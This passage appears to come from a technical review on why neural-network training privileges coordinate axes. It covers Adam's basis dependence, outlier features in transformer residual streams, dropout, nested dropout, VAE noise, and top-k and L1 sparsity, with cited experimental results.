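Squeeze-and-excitation layers, which Hu, Shen and Sun introduced in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2018), compute new scales for each image. The layer averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies the channel by that number. Like other input-dependent gates, these scales fix the axes if they vary independently of one another.

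Trained scales do not always vary that much. In a 50-layer network, Hu and colleagues found that the scales depended more on the class of object in the image in later layers, except in the final stage. In that stage, most scales in one block were close to 1, and those in the next block had almost the same pattern for every class, apart from an overall factor. Scales that keep the same ratios from input to input do not privilege a basis. Removing the final stage's squeeze-and-excitation layers raised the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

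### Why Adam depends on the axes

For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of the squared gradient. It changes the parameter by −ηm/(√s + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, after a standard correction for starting the averages at zero, m is the gradient g and √s is |g|. Every parameter for which |g| is much larger than ε therefore moves by almost exactly η, regardless of the size of its gradient.

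With a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step is −η(1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the gradient into about (0.71, 0.71), and the step becomes −η(1, 1). In the original axes this is −η(1.41, 0), a step 41% longer. Other angles also change the direction. The earlier rotation by 53 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), and Adam again steps by −η(1, 1). In the original axes this is −η(1.4, −0.2), which moves the second parameter although its gradient is zero. Plain gradient descent would step by −η(1, 0) in the original axes in all three cases.

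Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient entry, because squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. In general, changing coordinates before or after an Adam update gives the same result only if the change reorders the coordinates or flips their signs. For gradient descent, with or without momentum, the result is the same for every rotation. This is also true of a version of Adam that uses one shared average of squared gradients instead of one per parameter.

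Singh also shows the effect inside transformers. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so applying the same rotation to both matrices in a head leaves the scores unchanged. He trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but whose weights differed by such rotations. Under gradient descent or the shared-average version of Adam, the two models stayed the same up to rounding error. Under ordinary Adam, they diverged on the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56% of their size.

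The choice of axes can affect which solution Adam finds. Singh tested nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (one built from only three independent directions) from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. Each optimiser learned the matrix as a product of two full matrices, which biases gradient descent from a small start towards low rank. Unlike the bias in a diagonal network, this one does not favour particular axes. The four rotation-equivariant optimisers, whose updates rotate with the axes, had relative errors of at most 0.313 in every run, while the five that work coordinate by coordinate had errors of at least 0.337. When Singh gradually shared Adam's squared-gradient average across coordinates, Adam's error fell from 0.57 to 0.20. But rotation equivariance is not enough for good recovery. In further tests, one rotation-equivariant optimiser did worse than Adam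 at four of five matrix sizes.

Adam may also work well partly because it depends on the axes. Singh cites evidence that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) argues that theories of Adam must account for this sensitivity, and proposes the orthogonality of Adam's updates as a possible explanation.

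### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found residual-stream coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues asked why such extreme values should lie on coordinate axes. A feature in a random direction would spread over all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each. In their 200-million-parameter model, d was 1,280, so each coordinate would receive about 3% of the feature's size. Instead, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates, defined as those whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

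To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector with 99 entries of 1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers and one entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 63, compared with about 1 without the outlier.

If no axes are special, the kurtosis should average about 3. Drawing each entry of a vector independently from a normal distribution and then rescaling the vector gives a random direction. Features that lie in random directions therefore contribute normally distributed entries, and sums of these are also normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3 whatever their scale. The model's activations had far higher kurtosis on the original axes, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. However, a kurtosis of 3 does not rule out special axes, because features that lie on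 the axes can also produce it if their values are normally distributed.

Elhage and colleagues then considered LayerNorm as a possible cause, since it depends on the axes. However, their model with a single gain for the whole vector performed as well as one with LayerNorm, and its outliers were at least as extreme. Next they considered rounding error in computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features on separate coordinates. Rotating the trained single-gain model had a negligible effect, which counts against this explanation.

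They also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and its inverse when writing back, so all the layers computed in one set of axes while the residual stream used another. The second model used a different random rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original, and in both the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. With the shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the layers' axes. With independent rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers.

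So the outliers followed the axes that the layers' weights used, and they became large only when all layers used the same axes. Adam fits this pattern because it normalises updates along the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam by elimination, because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left. They had not tried another optimiser and said that an unknown mechanism might still contribute.

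### Changing the optimiser

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that the optimiser matters, but SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of the axes, because it does not adapt its step sizes at all.

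In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated these two properties with an optimiser called OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. The step sizes still adapt, but for each rotated axis instead of each weight. The table gives the ordinary kurtosis, whose neutral value is 3, in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters.

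| Normalisation | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm with one scale for the whole vector | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm with a scale for each channel | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| LayerNorm with a scale for each channel | 244.7 | 188.4 |

Rotating Adam's axes removed the outliers when the model had a single normalisation scale, but not when it had a scale for each channel. In the single-scale model, perplexity rose only from 26.6 to 26.8. This difference between the models is the clearest evidence here that a foldable scale can privilege the axes during training. The results also explain why removing the per-channel scales was not enough in Elhage and colleagues' experiment, where Adam still worked along the usual axes.

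All the models in this table used a modified softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that can add up to less than 1. The ordinary softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to often puts most of its weight on the first token, which is then called an *attention sink*. With the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 323.0 even with OrthoAdam and a single scale. In longer runs, also with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first. The attention mechanism therefore contributes to the first token's outliers, and the optimiser's axes do not explain why those outliers still line up with the coordinates.

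He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found a similar combination of causes. They measured kurtosis over each channel's typical size, so the minimum is 1 and the values aren't comparable with those above. Under AdamW, outliers appeared with every normalisation layer they tried, including one with no trainable scale. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, switching to SOAP, which runs AdamW in axes computed from past gradients, lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping AdamW but redesigning the transformer block to work without the usual normalisation layers lowered it to 12.0. At 7 billion parameters, the redesigned model's kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 for the standard model, at a similar loss. Adam's dependence on the axes therefore does not produce extreme outliers in every architecture.

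Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. Muon decomposes the averaged gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain its main directions and Σ its strength along each. It then uses UVᵀ as the update, which gives every direction equal strength. Rotating the gradient rotates this update in the same way. To save computation, Park and colleagues still trained the token embeddings with Adam in most runs. They also tested adding a learned matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream, which mixes the coordinates and which they could merge into the other weights after training. The table shows excess kurtosis (neutral value 0) in 1.4-billion-parameter models after 100 billion tokens.

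| Optimiser for weight matrices | Optimiser for embeddings | Normalisation scale | Embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Per channel | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | Per channel | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | Per channel | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | Per channel | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 |

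Replacing Adam in the weight matrices alone changed little. Using a single normalisation scale had the largest effect of any one further change, but only the full combination removed the outliers. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers forming anywhere in the network spread through the rest of it. The ablation did not combine Muon for the embeddings with a single scale, so it doesn't show whether the extra matrix is needed when no part of the model uses Adam.

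The full combination also kept kurtosis low over 1 trillion tokens, though training was about 2% slower than with Adam. With weights and activations in 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, while the Adam-trained model averaged 26.5%.

Skip connections help explain why outliers stay on their axes once they have formed. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a dense orthogonal mixing of d coordinates reduces excess kurtosis by a factor of about d. A skip connection prevents this by adding each coordinate of the layer's input to its output unmixed. In the paper's experiments, models with skip connections still became heavy-tailed under a version of Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole gradient matrices, but more gradually than under AdamW. Skip connections do not by themselves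 explain how the first outliers get onto an axis, because they preserve what is already there.

Changing the optimiser only at fine-tuning seems to have little effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight tasks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and nearly equal on the other two. Pre-training may already have established the outliers, but this comparison doesn't test that directly.

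### How Adam sustains large coordinates

Adam's normalisation can keep a coordinate large when the gradient alone could not. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.0001, its squared-gradient average is also tiny, so Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate η per step, as it would if the gradient were 1. Gradient descent would move the weight 10,000 times more slowly with the smaller gradient.

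McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied *massive activations* in Pythia-410m. These are extreme values on a few coordinates, typically at an attention sink. For each set of weights that writes to these coordinates, they calculated how strongly the loss pushed the weights to grow, as a fraction of their size. The push from the raw gradients was about 0.0001, far below the weight-decay rate of 0.01, so the weights should have shrunk. After Adam's normalisation, the push exceeded the decay rate, but for randomly chosen channels it stayed near zero.

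Weight decay also limits how large the values become. In runs with different decay rates λ, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay rate roughly halved the peak. When McClendon and colleagues removed weight decay near the peak, the overall scale of the activations kept rising.

These measurements do not explain why one coordinate becomes massive rather than another. In three training runs of Pythia-410m from different random seeds, no channel was among the three largest in more than one run. In the run tracked through training, the channels that ended up largest were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Adam privileges the coordinate axes, but chance early in training seems to determine which of them carry the outliers.

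### Concepts or numerical roles

An outlier coordinate can affect every other coordinate through normalisation. In a vector with 99 entries of 1 or −1 and one entry of 20, the root mean square is about 2.2, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to a magnitude of about 0.45. Without the outlier, their magnitude would stay at 1. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that trained models use outliers this way to control the strength of the other coordinates, and that removing them without compensation harms performance. The paper also adds a learned scale for each channel before RMSNorm. This scale can enlarge a chosen coordinate just before the normalisation, so the residual stream no longer needs to carry the extreme value. The scale changes the number RMSNorm divides by, so the next matrix cannot absorb it.

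Large values also affect training, because the gradient passing back through RMSNorm is inversely proportional to the root mean square of the input. Many later tokens attend to an attention sink, so their gradients accumulate there. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations regulate this concentration. McClendon and colleagues tested the inverse relationship by setting individual large channels to zero in a 51-million-parameter model. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever channel they removed. Removing the largest changed the root mean square by only about 5%. The gradient therefore seems to depend on the channels' combined size rather than on any particular channel.

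A numerical role would also explain why massive activations vary so little between texts. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as occupying fixed dimensions that are largely independent of the input. A coordinate with nearly the same value in every text cannot encode the text's topic.

Models can also learn to do without outliers. Before quantisation, Park and colleagues' outlier-free model averaged 41.4% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5% for the Adam-trained model. The outlier-free model still had attention sinks, so sinks do not require massive activations. Removing outliers from a trained model does damage because the other weights have adapted to them, but a model trained differently can perform the same function in another way. *S2D* (2026) similarly argues that the dominant directions in a model's weights encode meaning but that their extreme magnitudes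 are mostly artefacts of the optimiser.

Some outlier coordinates have a describable role. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked outliers in the language models BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training data. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) studied coordinates in the last layer that are extreme on most inputs, unlike massive activations, which are extreme only at certain tokens. In many models these coordinates raise the probability of common words, and the remaining coordinates outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. This role is closer to a default setting than to detecting a concept.

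Ordinary residual coordinates may also carry some meaning. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the native axes of 12 language models with random rotations. They used one set of sentences to match each unit in a second model to its most strongly correlated axis in the first, then measured the correlation on other sentences. The average was only slightly higher for native axes (0.27) than for random ones (0.25), but native axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. Native axes also better matched linguistic features and brain activity recorded while people read sentences. For brain activity, the correlations were 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, compared with 0.054 and 0.052 after rotation. In nearly every comparison, the native axes fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find.

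A difference of 0.02 in average correlation is small enough to be compatible with the seemingly random rotations between training runs that *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports.

Outliers could also produce part of the advantage, even if no ordinary coordinate has a meaning. Suppose 1,000 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 10,000. A random direction weights them all about equally, so about 91% of its variance comes from the outlier. After a random rotation, nearly every axis mostly reflects that one coordinate and matches other things less well. Giving all coordinates equal variance before the rotation would separate this effect from any meaning the ordinary coordinates have.

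## Dropout and reliance on single units

Dropout sets randomly chosen entries of a hidden vector to zero at each training step. The finished network doesn't use it, so, like Adam, it can only make training favour some axes. However, it may favour arrangements in which individual units are less important and less meaningful.

### Random masks and the axes

During training, dropout keeps each unit with probability θ, independently of the others, and sets it to zero otherwise. It divides the surviving values by θ so that each unit's average value stays the same.

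Suppose θ is one half. Dropout turns the hidden vector (5, 0) into either (0, 0) or (10, 0), so the noise always points along the vector. The earlier rotation by 53 degrees turns (5, 0) into (3, 4), which dropout turns into (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 8) or (6, 8), so the noise can also push the vector sideways. The next layer cannot undo this difference, because the mask changes at every step and the same weights have to work for every mask.

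Isotropic Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with the same variance to every entry. Rotating this noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so it favours no axes even though it acts on each coordinate separately. This holds only if the variances are equal. If the noise on an entry grows with the entry's size, as it does in dropout, the axes matter even when the noise is Gaussian.

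### The dropout penalty in a linear network

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, calculated what dropout adds to the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer. For an input x, hidden unit i, with incoming weights vᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, adds uᵢ(vᵢ·x) to the output. Dropout multiplies this contribution by 1/θ with probability θ and by 0 otherwise. The multiplier has mean 1 and variance λ = (1 − θ)/θ, so λ is 1 if dropout removes half the units.

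Because the noise averages to zero and is independent across units, it raises the expected squared error by the sum of the units' noise variances, which is λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²(vᵢ·x)². If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (vᵢ·x)² is ‖vᵢ‖². On average, then, training with dropout minimises the ordinary squared error plus this penalty:

λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

Rotating the hidden layer leaves the ordinary error unchanged but can change the penalty. Suppose the network computes the map diag(3, 1), which triples the first input and leaves the second alone, and λ is 1. The network can give each input its own unit, with incoming and outgoing weights of √3 for the first and 1 for the second. The penalty is then 9 + 1 = 10. After a rotation by 45 degrees, one unit computes about 1.22x₁ + 0.71x₂ and the other 1.22x₁ − 0.71x₂. All the incoming and outgoing weight vectors now have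 a squared length of 2, so the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. In general, the penalty after a rotation by an angle φ is 8 + 2cos²(2φ), so it is largest when each input has its own unit.

Dropout therefore breaks the rotation symmetry by favouring solutions that spread information across units, so it can privilege the axes while making single units less informative. In this example, a random-rotation control would show that the native axes are special because they match the two inputs worse than random axes do.

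Mianjy and colleagues prove that the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for every unit at the optimum. In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between units quickly shrank towards zero. Wider layers allow more spreading. For example, the lowest possible penalty for diag(3, 1) with r units is 16/r.

The penalty does not always determine a basis, though. For diag(1, 1), the penalty equals 2 at every rotation. With three hidden units, a rotation has three degrees of freedom, but making the three products equal imposes only two conditions, so a continuous range of rotations can reach the minimum.

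Dropout also changes which function the network learns. If it removes a fifth of the units, the best two-unit network for diag(3, 1) computes diag(2.6, 0.6), and each unit mixes both inputs. If it removes half, the best network computes diag(2, 0). Both units then respond only to the first input, so spreading the computation across them duplicates one component instead of mixing two.

### Co-adaptation

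Hinton and colleagues originally argued in 2012 that dropout should lead each unit to detect something useful on its own, and Srivastava and colleagues developed the argument in 2014. A unit that only corrects another unit's mistakes is useless whenever that other unit is missing, so dropout should discourage such *co-adaptation*. Srivastava and colleagues compared two autoencoders with 256 hidden units each, trained on handwritten digits. Many single units detected edges, strokes and spots in the autoencoder trained with dropout, while those in the other showed little recognisable structure.

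A unit can be useful on its own without representing one thing. In the diag(3, 1) network with one unit per input, deleting the first unit raises the expected squared error by 9. After the 45-degree rotation, deleting either unit raises it by only 4. The rotated network depends less on any one unit, as expected from the co-adaptation argument, even though each unit responds to both inputs.

Part of the linear analysis also applies to nonlinear networks. Zhang and Xu (2022) show in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* that for a network with one output and squared error, dropout in the last hidden layer adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the units' squared contributions to the output. A contribution of 4 from a single unit makes this sum 16, while contributions of 1 from each of four units make it 4. In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, training with this penalty instead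 of dropout gave a test accuracy above 88%, similar to that of dropout. Training without either gave 79%.

Zhang and Xu also found that dropout makes the units' incoming weights cluster around a few directions. Units in the same cluster compute nearly the same thing, so each may be as easy to interpret as a single unit doing that job alone.

When dropout also deletes inputs or units in earlier layers, its effect can be quite different. Helmbold and Long (2017) describe a network in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, and every weight equal to 1. For the input (1, −1) and a target of 8, the output is 0 and the squared error is 64. Deleting inputs and hidden units at random, each with probability one half, sometimes raises the output to 4 or 8, which lowers the average squared error to 54. The penalty is therefore −10, whereas in the linear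 network it can never be negative.

Helmbold and Long also prove that dropout can favour negative weights even when the correct output is just the sum of the inputs. They argue that this is a form of co-adaptation, since some weights then offset others. Dropout therefore does not always discourage co-adaptation.

### Ablating single units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how much image networks depend on single units. They set more and more units to zero, in ten random orders, and tracked accuracy. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, the five that generalised best were also more robust to this ablation than the five that generalised worst. In another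 192 training runs with varied settings, robustness and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.914.

Dropout gave only limited protection against the removal of units. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Training accuracy barely fell until they had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had removed during training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell quickly in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that copying information to other units can make a network less vulnerable to losing units, but that training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires.

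Morcos and colleagues also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more. A unit's class selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activity for its preferred class and b is its average activity for the others. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in the digit networks and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

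However, averaging over all classes hid much of the damage. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half of the units lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class. By this measure, selective units were more important than unselective ones.

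Zhou and colleagues also ablated randomly rotated directions, which Morcos and colleagues had not done. Removing a native unit usually did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a rotated direction did. This is good evidence that the native axes matter to that network's computation.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested whether networks need selective units. It points out that ablation can only reveal what a trained network uses, and that redundant units can hide one another's importance, so its experiments changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss. In one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced class selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering test accuracy. A network can rely on selective units even though another network performs just as well with less selective ones.

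Zhou and colleagues then tested dropout directly by training another AlexNet that randomly dropped half of the channels in its last convolutional layer. The number of interpretable units in that layer, by Bau and colleagues' measure, fell sharply. Removing a single unit also reduced accuracy on any one class much less. Overall accuracy was 2 percentage points lower, so slightly poorer learning may explain part of the change. But the result still fits the spreading account better than the idea that dropout makes units recognisable. In the layer before, which had no dropout, single units became more important to particular classes.

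### Tests of superposition and polysemanticity

Few studies have directly tested how dropout affects superposition or polysemanticity, and most of them used very small networks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on parity problems, at dropout rates from 0 to 90%. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations and calculated an effective number of features, e^H, where H is the entropy of the features' shares of total activation. By this measure, four equally active features count as 4, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2.

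Dropout reduced this number by up to half, with the sharpest falls in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies of important features take up space that other features would have used. Dropout could therefore reduce superposition, because the layer stores fewer features, while increasing polysemanticity, because each feature occupies more units. They call the result exploratory. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the networks learned the task less well.

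Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, explain why redundancy helps. If each layer erases 20% of a code with no redundancy, about 33% of the information survives five layers. A redundant code carries less information but lets the network repair each erasure, so a message using 80% of the full capacity can pass through every layer intact. In an image autoencoder, they found that stronger dropout concentrated the activations' variance in fewer directions, which suggests a more redundant code. But rotating the activations does not change this measure, so it cannot show whether single units became more or less interpretable.

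With dropout, some toy models align features with the axes instead of spreading them across the axes. These models compress features into a smaller hidden layer with no activation function and apply ReLU only at the output, so without dropout any rotation of the hidden layer gives the same function. In *superposition and dropout*, five features share two hidden units. When the features are very sparse, their directions form a regular pentagon. With dropout, the model stores at most two features on each axis, pointing in opposite directions. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output* also reports special axes, but with at least three patterns of behaviour at different dropout rates. These models differ from the linear network because they have an output ReLU and sparse features, so the spreading result may not apply to them.

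Noise or a sparsity penalty can also keep several features on one unit if the random starting weights put them there. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this can happen even in layers with enough units to give every feature its own.

### Self-repair in models trained without dropout

Language models can compensate for ablations even when trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such a model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original top answer.

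When an attention layer was replaced, a later attention layer often raised the top answer's score by more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it by less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that directly adds 2 points might therefore seem to add only 0.6 in an ablation experiment.

Researchers who found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues later showed that self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward robustness as dropout does.

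*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the tests to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary training text. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Part of it came from the final normalisation layer. Deleting a head's output can shorten the residual vector, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains, which repairs some of the damage without a backup head.

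Some apparent repair may come from corrections that layers also make in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer adds more, so removing that layer's contribution would also weaken the correction.

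GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout, which both architectures place after the attention and MLP layers. A correction is less useful if dropout may already have deleted what it was meant to correct. But these models differ from the others in many ways, and nobody has isolated dropout as the cause.

Most large language models now train without dropout. It is mainly meant to prevent overfitting, which is a greater danger when a network sees the same examples repeatedly. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that the largest models typically pass through their data only once, while dropout is known to help when data are repeated. Models pretrained for one pass without dropout are also easier to edit with MEND, which uses gradients to change what a model has learned. Dropout therefore cannot explain special axes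 in most current language models, but it remains relevant to older models and to training on repeated data.

### Nested dropout and Matryoshka training

Other patterns of deletion can concentrate information instead of spreading it. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014), Rippel, Gelbart and Adams draw a random cut-off k at each step, keep the first k units and delete the rest. The first unit is almost always present and the last one rarely is, so the network does best by putting the most useful information in the earliest units.

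Suppose a linear autoencoder has two hidden units that read orthogonal directions, and its decoder writes each unit's value back along the direction that unit reads. The data vary along two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 9 and 1. With both units, the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, whatever the angle of the hidden axes. With only the first unit, whose direction is at an angle φ to the higher-variance direction, the expected squared error is 1 + 8sin²φ. If the second unit is dropped half the time, the average error is 0.5 when φ is 0 degrees and 2.5 when φ is 45 degrees.

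By the same reasoning, the first k units must capture as much variance as any k directions can, for every k. If the variances all differ, unit k must represent the kth *principal component*, which is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier ones. Nested dropout thus determines each axis of a linear network up to scale and sign, although the function the network computes does not.

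Principal components are not necessarily concepts: in the earlier example of French text and dogs, the first component would combine the two.

*Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati et al., 2022) applies a similar idea to embeddings, the vectors that systems use to compare or classify inputs. Instead of drawing a random cut-off, it adds up the losses for several fixed lengths, such as the first 8, 16 and 32 entries, so users can shorten an embedding without retraining. If a linear layer takes the embedding as input, rotating entries 9 to 16 among themselves changes none of these losses, because every length includes either all of those entries or none. The training objective therefore orders the blocks but doesn't favor any particular axes within a block.

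Matryoshka sparse autoencoders train nested sets of learned features in the same way. Bereska and colleagues list them among the designs that improve feature recovery. The autoencoders' activation functions already fix the axes, so the nesting mainly determines which features come first.

### Noise in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also adds noise to each hidden coordinate, but it learns how much. For every input, the encoder gives coordinate i a mean and a noise level σᵢ, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the noisy values. A second term in the loss pulls the coordinates towards a standard normal distribution. That distribution is the same in every direction, so only the separate noise levels distinguish the axes.

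In a linear decoder, let wᵢ be the weight vector for coordinate i. Noise with variance σᵢ² on that coordinate adds σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² to the squared error, so the encoder should add less noise to coordinates with longer weight vectors. If the variance of reconstruction errors is set to 1 and the noise levels are optimal, the noise adds ½ Σ ln(1 + ‖wᵢ‖²) to the loss. For two perpendicular weight vectors of lengths 3 and 1, this is ½(ln 10 + ln 2), or about 1.50. Rotating the hidden axes by 45 degrees gives both vectors a squared length of 5 and raises the added loss to ln 6, or about 1.79.

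The rotation that lowered the dropout penalty raises the loss in a VAE. The encoder sets a separate noise level for each coordinate, so it can add less noise to the sensitive direction than to the other only if each direction has its own coordinate. If the vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, every rotation gives the same loss.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) argue in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that a similar effect occurs in nonlinear VAEs. Independent noise on each coordinate encourages the decoder to map small changes in different coordinates to orthogonal changes in its output. This could explain why single VAE coordinates sometimes match recognisable properties, such as an object's size or position.

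The match between coordinates and the data's underlying properties is unreliable, though. Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models on data for which they knew those properties. How well the coordinates matched them depended more on the random seed and the training settings than on the choice of method.

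## Top-k selection and L1 penalties on activations

Top-k selection keeps the k largest entries of a hidden vector and sets the rest to zero, whereas dropout zeroes entries at random. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the entries to the training loss, so training pushes most of them toward zero. Both top-k selection and L1 penalties make activity sparse, meaning few units are active on any one input. Many researchers expect rarely active units to match recognisable concepts.

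### What each operation leaves free

With k = 1, top-k turns (3, 2) into (3, 0) and (1, 2) into (0, 2). Reordering the entries beforehand only reorders the results, and multiplying both entries by the same positive number only scales them, so the next layer can compensate for either change. Multiplying the entries by different numbers can change which one is larger. If the second entry is doubled first, the vectors become (3, 4) and (1, 4), and top-k turns both into (0, 4), so no later layer can recover the difference between them.

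Top-k is therefore stricter than ReLU, which allows each unit its own positive scale. A variant that ranks entries by absolute value also allows sign flips. Both versions act as gates with values of 0 or 1, and like other gates, they fix the axes only if those values vary across inputs. If top-k selected the same k units on every input, removing the other units would make the selection step unnecessary. Routers in mixture-of-experts models apply top-k to whole subnetworks instead of single entries.

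In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) made top-k the only nonlinearity in the hidden layer. On images of handwritten digits and toys, these autoencoders gave better classification than several alternatives, including networks trained with dropout. Top-k is one of several *winner-take-all* rules, which keep only the strongest activations. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) used a rule that limits how often each unit is active across a batch of inputs. This rule compares a unit's activations only with one another, so each unit can be rescaled by its own positive factor without changing which activations are kept.

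Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, from 1 to 1.41. An L2 penalty sums the squares, so it stays at 1. The difference grows with the number of units. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates has an L1 norm of 64.

| Operation | Changes of coordinates it allows | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k by value | Reordering and one common positive scale | The network's function |
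| Top-k by absolute value | Reordering, sign flips and one common scale | The network's function |
| L1 penalty | Reordering and sign flips | The training objective |
| L2 penalty | All rotations and reflections | The training objective |

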